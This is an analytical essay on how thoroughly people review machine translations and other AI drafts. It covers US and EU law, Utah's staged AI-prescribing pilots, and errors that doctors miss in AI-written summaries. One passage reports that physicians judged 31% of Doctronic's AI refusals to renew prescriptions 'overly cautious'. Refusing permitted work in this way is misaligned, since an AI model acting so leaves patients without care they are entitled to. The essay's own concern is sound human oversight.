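Reviewers of warning templates need to check tone as well as accuracy. *¿Aviso o Alerta?* (2022), a study by Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues, found that "aviso", a common Spanish translation of "warning", conveyed too little urgency to many Spanish speakers in the United States. Light post-editing would leave the word unchanged because it is a correct translation. But tone affects whether people act on a warning, so the templates need full review and preferably a test with readers.

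Most public health information doesn't need to be published within minutes. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* describes complaints that several US states and territories received during the Covid-19 pandemic about inaccurate or confusing translations on official websites. Machine translation was the likely cause. If so, the review probably failed, and urgency is a poor excuse, because an agency can publish a raw translation quickly and have a translator correct it the next day if the page will stay online for months.

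### When an unchecked translation is better than waiting

Several of these studies compare machine translation with a professional's work, but many patients are never offered a professional translation. In the UCSF Action Research Center interview *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received written discharge instructions in that language. She argues that the risk of an inaccurate machine translation should be weighed against the risk of providing only English. Martos and colleagues report that professional translations, when hospitals order them, may take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but more commonly take several days.

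The other common substitute is a relative or an untrained staff member. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* cites evidence that they make consequential errors more often than professional interpreters do. A child interpreting for a parent may also not know the medical words in either language.

A patient who takes the wrong dose because of a bad translation may never find out why they became ill, and hospitals seldom keep a record of what someone typed into a free app. Slator mentions a 2020 review of research on raw machine translation in health care that found no documented case of serious harm, but because such harm is so hard to trace, this is weaker evidence than it sounds that the worry is overdone. People talking face to face can also ask again when something sounds odd, while a patient reading a sheet at home that evening often can't. This weakens the argument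 in *Lost in translation*, a newspaper column (Emerson, 2026), that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can work in most places.

The comparison can be put in rough numbers. Let *u* be the chance that a patient without a translation makes a serious mistake before a checked version arrives, and *m* the same chance for a patient with an unchecked translation. If a mistake caused by a wrong translation does *k* times as much harm as one caused by having no translation, the unchecked version is better when

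*k* × *m* < *u*

Suppose 20% of patients given a sheet in English would make a serious mistake while they waited, compared with 8% of those given a raw translation. The raw translation is then better unless its mistakes do, on average, more than 2.5 times as much harm. They might, because patients reading a fluent but wrong translation don't know they need help, as they would with a sheet they couldn't read.

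These percentages are invented. The real ones depend on the language and on what else the patient gets. Judging by the Seattle results, raw output from the system the hospital tried would probably pass this test in Spanish and fail it in Somali. If an interpreter has already gone through the instructions aloud, *u* may be only 5%, and the translated sheet has to be much better to be worth the risk.

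A patient bears the risk of waiting, so may reasonably accept an imperfect translation. The police cases are different because the officer at a traffic stop wants the quick answer, but a driver who misunderstands bears most of the risk. Courts can also wait. Delaying an asylum hearing by a week is a burden, but a person sent back to danger because of a mistranslated pronoun may have no remedy. Raw output can help a lawyer sort through documents, but no decision should rest on a passage until someone who knows both languages has checked it.

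#### Safeguards

A hospital should start with the documents and languages that the software handles well and leave the harder ones to people. Brewster and colleagues would allow fully automatic translation only for low-risk tasks such as scheduling appointments, and only in languages in which the software has passed rigorous tests. That seems right, but the date and place of an appointment still need an automatic check, because an error could make a patient miss a cancer scan.

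For sheets with medical instructions, several cheap measures would help:

- **Clean up the English first.** Doctors should correct typing errors and write "stop taking" instead of "hold".
- **Reuse approved translations.** This suits the standard wording on doses and warning signs.
- **Print both languages.** A pharmacist, a nurse or an English-speaking relative can then spot a discrepancy.
- **Go through the sheet with an interpreter.** Taira and colleagues recommend that patients then explain the instructions back in their own words.
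- **Label the translation.** The label should be in the patient's language, with a phone number where someone who speaks it can answer questions.

A label without a phone number mostly protects the hospital. Patients learn that something may be wrong but have no way to find out what.

The most useful safeguard is to treat the quick version as temporary. A patient could go home with a raw or lightly edited sheet, and a linguist could check it the same day. The median sheet in the Seattle study had 243 words, which would take about 23 minutes to edit at the speed of Brewster's linguists, so most of the delay of several days must come from queues and administration. US health rules already require a qualified human translator to check machine translations when accuracy is essential, so a US hospital can't put off the check for those sheets and needs a linguist on call.

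If the linguist has time to check only part of the sheet, the medicines, doses and reasons to come back should come first. This is a light edit because clumsy sentences stay. But the hospital should pay for full accuracy and a second reader for those three items, and phone the patient if the linguist or the second reader finds a mistake.

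## Laws that require a person to review AI output

Buyers and suppliers can usually decide how much review a machine translation gets. US health care is an exception, because a federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations of certain texts. The European Union's AI Act also covers human oversight and review, but its provisions apply to many kinds of AI and barely mention translation.

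### The US rule for health care

The regulation implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes, including by national origin. Failing to communicate with patients who speak little English can count as discrimination. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) explain in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* that the regulation applies to virtually every organisation in the health system, including hospitals, doctors' offices, nursing homes and insurers that receive federal money. It doesn't apply to ordinary police work or court hearings.

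The current wording is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation when:

- the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care;
- accuracy is essential; or
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

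Any one of these conditions is enough to require review. The first two concern the harm an error could do, while the third mostly concerns how likely the software is to make one. A short, simple sentence about a dose therefore needs review, and so does a technical leaflet in which an error would do little harm. *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (Nguyen, 2026), a lawyer's guide for health organisations, concludes that many health care documents are likely to meet at least one condition.

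The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained the rule in a 2024 letter to health organisations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*. A qualified translator must have shown that they can write and understand both languages proficiently. They must also be able to translate accurately and impartially, without omissions or additions, and follow professional ethics. An employee's own claim to know the language isn't enough, so a hospital that wants a bilingual nurse to review translations needs some evidence of the nurse's skill. A doctor who checks a back-translation doesn't meet the requirement.

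### A reminder, a consent form and a discharge sheet

The regulation doesn't list types of document, so a hospital has to apply the three conditions itself. The table shows one reasonable way to apply them to three common types.

| Condition | Appointment reminder | Consent form | Discharge instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical to rights, benefits or access | Arguably | Yes | Usually |
| Accuracy essential | For the date, time and place | Yes | Yes |
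| Complex, non-literal or technical language | Rarely | Usually | Usually |

The appointment reminder is the hardest case because it looks like routine administration, but the date, time and place have to be right. As with public warnings, a qualified translator can review a template once, and software can then fill in and check the details. If the reminder also tells the patient when to stop eating or which medicines to stop taking, accuracy is plainly essential and the translator should review those instructions too. The California Health Care Foundation (2026) reports that organisations piloting AI language tools are keeping to "lower-risk" uses, including instructions before a visit. Instructions about fasting before surgery fit that description less well than directions to the car park do.

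A consent form usually meets all three conditions. If the hospital reuses the form, one careful review can cover thousands of patients, but anything a doctor adds for a particular patient needs its own review.

Discharge instructions cost more to review because doctors write much of the text new for each patient. They would still be hard to exempt, given the error rates in the hospital studies. Youdelman and de Kervor list both consent forms and discharge papers among the documents that must come with a notice offering language help. That duty is separate from the duty to review, but it suggests regulators consider these documents important.

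The HHS letter allows the translator's check to be delayed in emergencies. An ambulance crew with no other help available may use machine translation if a qualified translator checks it as soon as practicable. A hospital probably could not use this exception for every patient discharged on a Friday evening. The exception appears only in the letter, which is not binding, and not in the regulation's paragraph on machine translation.

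For texts that meet none of the conditions, the letter advises warning patients that the translation may contain errors. The regulation does not require this warning. Nguyen points out that when HHS issued the rule in May 2024, it declined to require human review of all machine translation or to require hospitals to tell patients when they used it.

### Is the rule still in force?

The review requirement appears to still be in force in December 2026. On 22 October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The government's notice of the decision, published in the Federal Register (2026) in June, does not list section 92.201 among the affected provisions, and it confirms that the provisions it does not list remain in force. The eCFR text still contained the requirement on 20 July.

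Three days later, HHS changed its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which also bans discrimination by national origin in programmes that receive federal money. HHS will now look for intentional discrimination, and will no longer treat a policy as a violation merely because it harms one group more than others. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI, so it doesn't repeal the review requirement under Section 1557.

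It may still make bad translations harder to challenge. A hospital that gives Somali speakers unusable instructions is probably saving money or being careless, not acting out of hostility to Somalis. Such cases now rely more on Section 1557. HHS enforces that law case by case and gives substantial weight to the importance of the communication. A department that has narrowed one civil rights regulation may not be eager to pursue cases under another.

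Some states have added their own rules. According to Nguyen, Texas requires disclosure when AI is used in health care services or treatment, and California requires a disclaimer on AI communications unless a person has reviewed them. A California bill, AB 1242, would have gone further by excluding AI without human review from the definition of a qualified translator. CalMatters' tracking page, *AB 1242* (2025), records that a committee held the bill on 13 August 2026. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

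### What the health care rule leaves open

The regulation specifies who must do the review, but not how thorough it must be. A hospital could ask a qualified translator for light post-editing, full post-editing or only a quick look, and call any of these a review.

The regulation and the HHS letter give some indirect guidance on how much editing is needed. The regulation requires language services to be "accurate and timely", and according to the letter, the purpose of the review is to ensure accuracy. An edit that aims only for ISO's "merely comprehensible" text would therefore be hard to defend, but one that follows the TAUS guidelines for light post-editing would probably be acceptable, because they require accuracy. The regulation doesn't require elegant style, so a hospital has no legal reason to pay for full post-editing of a discharge sheet that is accurate and clear.

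There is also no set limit on the errors a reviewed translation may contain. If a reviewer corrects nine serious errors in a patient's sheet but misses a tenth, the hospital has met the specific duty to review the translation but arguably failed the general duty to be accurate. A missed error doesn't prove that the review was careless, since professionals miss many errors, but the hospital needs some standard for deciding when to have a sheet checked again.

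The paragraph on machine translation doesn't mention records. Youdelman and de Kervor note that organisations with 15 or more employees must appoint a coordinator whose duties include record-keeping, but this duty doesn't specify what the hospital should record about a review. Without the reviewer's name, the time spent and the version they approved, an investigator would struggle to establish whether someone reviewed the translation or only signed it off. The time spent would particularly help to identify approvals too fast to have included a full comparison.

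### Translation in federal agencies' decisions

In memorandum M-25-21, guidance issued in April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to apply extra safeguards when they use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, operator training, suitable human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

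OMB's previous memorandum, from March 2024, dealt with translation directly. OMB presumed that live machine translation affected people's rights if no competent interpreter or translator was present and the conversation directly informed an agency's decision. That covered an interview about a benefit claim, but not a tourist asking a park ranger for directions.

Under the 2025 definition, whether AI is high-impact depends on how much the decision relies on its output. When an official can't read the original, an agency has only a weak argument that the official's judgment, rather than the translation, is the principal basis for refusing a claim. In the Afghan asylum case, the judge personally weighed evidence that was partly wrong because software had changed "I" to "we". An agency should therefore treat a translation as high-impact whenever an official relies on it for a fact that could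 change the outcome.

The phrase "suitable human oversight" doesn't specify how thoroughly a person must review the output. An official who approves each decision is overseeing the process, but can't check the translation without knowing both languages.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, including many used in asylum cases, policing, courts, hiring and public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

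Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it. This resembles graded review, but without named levels. The article does not generally require a person to check each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a person's face in video footage, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

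#### Translation as a preparatory task

Article 14 won't apply to many translation tools. A general translation program isn't high-risk just because an asylum office uses it. Even a system intended for a high-risk area can be exempt if it only does preparatory work for a later assessment. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the translation of initial documents as an example, on the grounds that such tasks have very little effect on the assessment.

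That is reasonable if an official uses the translation to decide which file a letter belongs in, but much less so if the official then judges the applicant's honesty from it, because the translation still comes before the assessment but now also supplies its facts. A provider that wants to use the exemption has to document why its system isn't high-risk, and should state in that documentation whether officials will have a qualified person check any passage they rely on.

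#### Labels for published text

Article 50(4) affects translation more immediately. Organisations must disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act exempts text that has undergone "human review or editorial control", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, if a person or organisation has editorial responsibility for publishing it. Article 50 doesn't mention translation, but a public body that publishes machine-translated health advice would be wise to assume that the article applies.

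The European Commission (2026) covers this exception in a section of its July guidelines. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood (2026), the guidelines require substantive human review, not a cursory check. If AI then makes a material change to the approved text, the exception no longer applies. An agency that runs an automatic post-editor after human review could therefore lose the exception, so the human review should come last.

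A reviewer who compares the whole translation with the original and corrects its meaning would probably meet this standard, even if the style stayed clumsy, but one who only smooths the wording probably would not. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that the draft guidelines defined published text as text that an indefinite and relatively large number of readers can access, which excluded private messages and internal documents. Under that definition, a discharge sheet for one patient needs no label under Article 50(4), although an error in it could be far more dangerous than one in a press release.

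Both this exception and California's disclaimer rule let an organisation choose between reviewing a text and warning the reader. This encourages review, but it also leaves readers without a warning when the reviewer has missed an error. If an error in the text could injure someone, it would be safer to review it thoroughly and still tell readers that a machine produced the first version.

#### When the provisions apply

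The EU postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new dates below come from Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, and the date for Article 50 comes from the European Commission.

| Provision | Applies from |
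|---|---|
| Article 50(4), labels for published text | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 14, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, then, the labelling requirement already applies, but the human oversight requirement is still a year away for most high-risk systems.

### Legal minimums or free choice

The health care rule comes closer to setting the review level by the kind of text, while ISO's standards let the buyer and supplier choose it. A fixed level is easier to enforce, and it protects patients who had no part in the agreement. But a rule based only on the text doesn't account for how well the software translates each language.

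Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewing a discharge sheet costs 23 dollars and that a serious error does 2,000 dollars of harm on average, of which the hospital would bear only 5%. Review lowers the chance of a serious error from 2% to 1% in Spanish and from 40% to 20% in Somali.

| | Spanish | Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | $23 | $23 |
| Harm prevented, on average | $20 | $400 |
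| Part of that harm the hospital would have paid for | $1 | $20 |

A hospital that considers only its own costs would review neither sheet. A rule that requires review of both wastes 3 dollars on each Spanish sheet but gains 377 dollars on each Somali one, so it has a net benefit unless the hospital issues more than about 125 Spanish sheets for every Somali one. Reviewing only the Somali sheets would be better still, but the hospital would need reliable error rates for each language and a reason to act on them.

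A fixed rule can also do harm if it makes translation so slow or expensive that patients get nothing in their own language. The US regulation reduces that risk by requiring hospitals to take reasonable steps to give every patient meaningful access, so they can't avoid the cost of review by giving everyone instructions in English. That duty is hard to enforce, though, and few patients know enough about the rules to complain.

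The best compromise is probably a legal minimum for texts that could cause serious harm, with the parties free to agree on anything stricter. The US health care rule already contains most of that minimum. It could also require the reviewer to compare the whole translation with the original, correct anything that changes the meaning and record which version they approved. Hospitals could still decide how much to spend on style and whether to pay for a second reviewer.

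## Monitoring the scheme and moving work between levels

People set a review level, by contract or by law, for the use they know about. Readers may later use the text for something else, by forwarding it, pasting a paragraph into a report or basing a decision on it. The translation system may also change, so someone has to monitor the scheme after delivery and decide when to check more closely and when it is safe to check less.

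### Texts that outlive their purpose

The clearest documented case is the arrest of the Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook translation. Most cases are probably more ordinary and go unrecorded. For example, a post-editor lightly edited the pump company's service bulletin so that purchasing staff could see whether it applied to them. One of them might forward it to the workshop because it is already in English, and a technician might then use it to measure out the corrosion inhibitor. The dose would be right if the post-editor had followed the brief, but no second person would have checked it.

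A label on the translation could prevent this:

> This machine translation from German was lightly post-edited on 7 December 2026. It is suitable only for deciding whether the bulletin applies to your pumps, not for maintenance. It expires on 7 June 2027, or earlier if the manufacturer changes the bulletin. Any other use requires a new review, which you can request from the translation desk.

"Lightly post-edited" means little to a technician, so the label also has to give the permitted use in plain words. It should appear on every page, since people forward single pages. It will still disappear when someone copies a paragraph into an email.

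If a company stores lightly edited sentences in a translation memory without their review level, the software may later offer them to a translator working on a maintenance manual, where they look like approved translations. The memory should store the review level with each sentence, and a translator working at a higher level should treat lightly edited sentences as raw machine output.

An expiry date makes people ask again whether the original has changed and what they are using the text for, even if the translation is still correct. Utah sets a similar limit in its pilots of AI prescribing. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions there, can renew a drug for only 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, and after a limited number of refills the patient has to see a clinician. According to Healthesystems, a company that manages drug benefits, the Doctronic agreement also requires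 that pharmacists can tell which renewals came from the AI, and they can refer any of them to a physician. This label is better than most because the pharmacist who reads it can act on it.

Anyone who wants to use a translation for a new purpose should have to answer the sorting questions again. If the answers put it at a higher level, the reviewer should compare the whole text with the original, even if someone did so the first time. The earlier corrections still save some work.

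### Records that an outsider can check

To let an outsider verify the reviews, the organisation needs to keep a record of each job:

| Record | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Original, raw output and delivered text | To grade the translation again and see what the reviewer changed |
| System, version and prompt | To find other texts with the same fault |
| Permitted use, review level and expiry date | To check that the level suited the use |
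| The brief and pass mark in force that day | To judge the reviewer by the right instructions |
| Reviewer's name, qualifications and time spent | To spot unqualified or implausibly fast reviewers |
| Errors found, by severity, and the decision | To compare with an independent evaluation |
| Recipients, complaints and later corrections | To recall a faulty text |

People tend to forget to keep track of who receives the output. A company that sends out raw output and checks it the next day can correct a mistake only if it knows who has the text.

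An outside assessor should choose which jobs to examine, because a supplier asked to pick examples will probably send its best work. A requirement to keep records for this check would fit naturally in the 2026 draft of ISO 18587, under its clauses on feedback, closing a project or evaluating translations.

Utah already requires something close to this of the companies in its AI prescribing pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on how often physicians agreed with the AI, how often it handed patients to a person, and what users complained about. Outside auditors examine decision logs with the patients' identities removed. Anyone can look up what a company has to report in its public agreement.

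### Utah's acne pilot

One of these pilots starts by checking every case, then relaxes the checks in steps. Since 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI has prescribed acne creams to adults in Utah who pay $4.99 a month. It can choose only from a list of approved topical treatments and can't treat severe acne.

As Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* has the second stage cover roughly the next 500 patients, which would take it to about the 600th. The state office's own description differs more:

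| Stage | Press reports | State office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each prescription | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
| 2 | Daily review after the AI has prescribed | Weekly review after the AI has prescribed |
| 3 | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly audit of at least 10% |

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) is the source for the daily reviews. The correct version is the one in the contract. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and its partners, Nolla must follow the safety protocol in its approved proposal, and all parties must sign any change. Nolla also can't use the waiver for services outside the proposal without new approval.

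Weekly checks can expose a problem before it affects as many patients as it would under monthly checks. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update makes 2% of them wrong. A monthly audit of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of the bad ones, but by then about 20 patients have received them. Four weekly samples of 25 take the same amount of reading and have a 40% chance of exposing the problem in the first week and a 64% chance by the end of the second.

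#### What 100 or 500 clean cases would show

By the sampling formula for pass marks, 100 cases without a harmful error are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. The next table gives the chance that a harm would appear at all:

| True rate of the harm | Seen at least once in 100 patients | Seen at least once in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
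| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The early stages would expose a common fault but probably miss a rare one. Showing that a harm affects fewer than one patient in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases in which it did not occur, and showing that it affects fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If none of them had contained a harmful error, the limit would be about 0.03%. But the company reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, which doesn't show how many of the disagreements could have hurt someone. Measuring agreement also can't detect a bad reaction to the cream two weeks later.

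For most acne creams, a few hundred cases may well be enough, because a patient who gets a rash can stop using the cream. The exclusions are more worrying. The system must turn away pregnant patients, for example, and the state requires it to miss none of these "hard stops" before it moves on. If 2% of applicants are pregnant, 500 applicants would include about ten, and a system that misses one pregnant applicant in ten would still have a 35% chance of catching them all.

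The remedy is to test the exclusions with made-up patients, and the state has outside auditors stress-test them. A translation buyer could similarly insert known errors into reviewers' work from time to time and count how many they catch, provided someone removes any they miss before delivery.

### Evidence for moving work down

Utah's thresholds for relaxing review are mostly rates of agreement between physicians and the AI. Nolla needs at least 95%. Legion Health's AI, which renews psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Physicians can therefore disagree with it at most four times in the first group and nine times in the second. A higher threshold makes sense where a mistake could do more harm.

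Like an average error score, an agreement rate doesn't distinguish a quibble from a dangerous mistake. Doctronic therefore graded its disagreements by risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports that no disagreement in the first few months was worse than "minor-to-moderate".

The way a company counts agreement also affects the result. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in its first five months. A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This procedure can only raise the figure, since nobody reviewed the approved cases again. If a second physician had objected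 to 9% of those as well, both would have approved only 83%. It would be fairer to send the second physician a mixture of approved and disputed cases without saying which was which.

The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might not know that anything was missing, much as a reviewer who reads a translation without the original might not notice an omission. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

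Utah has since corrected one weakness in the Doctronic scheme. The pilot could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications needs 250 of its own. With ten groups of equal size, the old rule would have allowed the move after 25 cases in each, and 25 cases without errors are compatible with an error rate of up to 11%. With 250 error-free cases, the limit is 1.2%. For the same reason, translation buyers should keep a separate count for each language and type of text.

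A buyer considering dropping the second reviewer can start with how many serious errors that reviewer has caught. Suppose the second reviewer costs 30 dollars per text and has found no serious errors in the last 100 texts. The first reviewer could still be missing one in up to 3% of texts, so the second check may be worth paying for if such an error would do more than 1,000 dollars of harm (30 divided by 0.03). If the harm would be less, the buyer can reasonably drop the check. After 1,000 texts with no serious errors found, the threshold rises to about 10,000 dollars.

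Once the second reviewer has gone, though, nobody is measuring what the first one misses, so the buyer should keep a second check on a random sample indefinitely. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, raised a related objection to Utah's pilots, that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Sampled review is always episodic, which seems acceptable for acne creams but much less so for drugs where one wrong renewal could be fatal.

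### Triggers for moving work up

Moving work up should need far less evidence than moving it down, because a few weeks of unnecessary review usually cost less than a serious error. The parties can agree on the triggers in advance:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A critical error reaches a reader | Warn the recipients, recheck similar texts already delivered, and review new ones at the next level up |
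| New model version, prompt or setting | Return to the starting level until a fresh sample passes |
| New language or subject | Have people review everything at first |
| A complaint about meaning | Check that text at once, and similar ones if the complaint is right |
| Evaluation scores get worse | Move that language or type of text up while someone finds the cause |

In Utah's acne pilot, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report immediately suspends autonomous prescribing until further notice, without anyone having to argue for it, and physicians again review every case. But the rule works only if the patient connects the harm with the prescription and the company reports it. Applicants to Utah's programme must also plan how to return to the previous phase if their safety figures worsen, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for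 AI-in-Healthcare Products*.

Small changes to the system are easy to overlook. Doctronic's physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew "overly cautious", and one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. That may be an improvement, but the 91% agreement came from the more cautious version. The tuned version would have no track record on the cases it newly approves, so physicians should review every one of them for a while. The same applies when a translation supplier rewrites the prompt to get freer, more natural sentences.

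Sometimes only part of the work needs to move to another level. Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and continued the rest of the pilot. If a translation system keeps getting doses wrong, a buyer can likewise send every sentence that contains a dose to full review and keep light post-editing for the rest.

The person who decides to move work down also shouldn't be the one who saves money by it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the state had approved the Doctronic pilot without consulting the board, and urging the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused in the *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal. That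 was a fair answer for the first phase, but it did not address what would happen later. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group that discusses new proposals before the state approves them.

People must also be willing to report problems. Under Utah's agreements, a case that the AI hands to a person counts as the system working correctly, and the state says companies gain nothing by handing over fewer. Translation contracts often discourage reporting, because a supplier who admits an error may lose part of the fee. A buyer could waive the deduction for errors that the supplier reports first.

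### Sharing reports of errors

A single organisation sees too few cases to learn much about rare errors, but many organisations use the same software. If one hospital finds that its system translates "hold the medicine" into Chinese as "keep taking the medicine", every other hospital with that system would want to know.

ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, expanded its Problem Reporting Network in 2026 to cover AI errors in patient care. The network has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. Health workers can now also report wrong or unsafe AI output, which would presumably include a mistranslated discharge sheet. Reporting is free and confidential, and covers errors caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when it identifies a hazard.

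ECRI started this because no central body in health care tracks how often AI tools go wrong. It surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Of these, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to establish how common errors are. But another 35% weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong output, which is worrying because noticing errors is their job, and an organisation's triggers won't go off if it can't recognise its errors.

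Voluntary reports can't supply an error rate either, because nobody knows how many outputs were fine or how many errors went unreported. A rise in reports may only mean that more people have heard of the network. Reports are most useful as warnings about particular faults, so a report on a translation should include the original sentence, the output, the languages, the system and its version, and the review level, and leave out anything that identifies the patient. Other users can then search their own records for the same phrase and recheck the texts that contain it.

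## Applying graded review to other AI outputs

Doctors, programmers and lawyers now correct AI drafts too, usually without agreeing in advance how thorough the check should be. Much of the translation scheme would suit them. They can let the use of the output set the depth of review, list beforehand the errors they will accept, and grade errors by severity so that one critical error fails the whole draft. The levels might look like this:

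| Output | Light review | Full review | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge summary | Check diagnoses, medicines and follow-up against the patient's record | Also read the record for anything missing, and fix the structure and wording | A drug the patient must not take |
| Code change | Run the tests, and have a person check what the change could break | Have a person read every line and question the design | Lost data or a security hole |
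| Legal brief | Open every cited source and check that it supports the point | Also look for cases that go against the client, and rework the argument | An invented case |

Light post-editing saves money because the editor corrects less. The editor can still compare the whole translation with the original, since the two texts are about the same length. A hospital record can be a hundred times longer than its summary, so a light review of the summary has to save money by checking less as well as correcting less. Whoever orders the review should know which checks the reviewer will skip.

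### Hospital discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a paediatric emergency department that provides the most direct evidence on what doctors miss. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

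| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Caught by the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

The doctors had presumably just seen the child, so they would have noticed a symptom or test that never happened. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it looks like something they meant to write. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. Translation editors in the QE4PE experiment were also weak at catching acronym errors. A hospital could keep a list of approved expansions and have the software leave every other abbreviation as written.

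The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a manager who counted edits would have thought the review was working well. Families understood both kinds of document about equally well. The assessors found no discrepancy they considered serious in any final record, but with only 58 records, the true rate of serious errors could still be about one in 20.

Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a study with a similar pattern. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of AI summaries than of other summaries, but the senior doctors who read them afterwards flagged more inaccuracies in the AI summaries. The hospital has since linked each fact in an AI summary to its source. This should make false statements quicker to check, but it doesn't help reviewers find facts that the summary left out.

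Experience protects reviewers less than one might hope. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
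|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures don't show how often radiologists make mistakes in practice. Still, they are some evidence that reviewers should form an opinion before they see the AI's output. For a discharge summary, the doctor could write down the main diagnosis and any changes in medicines before opening the draft. This takes a minute or two and gives the doctor something to compare the draft with.

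#### Missing information

Omissions are harder to find than false statements. Suppose a doctor is reviewing an AI-written discharge summary that contains 20 facts from a 40-page record. Looking up each fact might take 30 seconds, or ten minutes in all. To check that nothing important is missing, the doctor would have to read all 40 pages, which takes 80 minutes at two minutes a page. Few doctors will do that for a routine discharge, and a doctor with that much time could write the summary without AI.

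In a 10-week pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors received draft discharge summaries from a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. They used AI text in their final notes for 57% of 384 discharges. The main remaining concern was missing details, according to the synopsis in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

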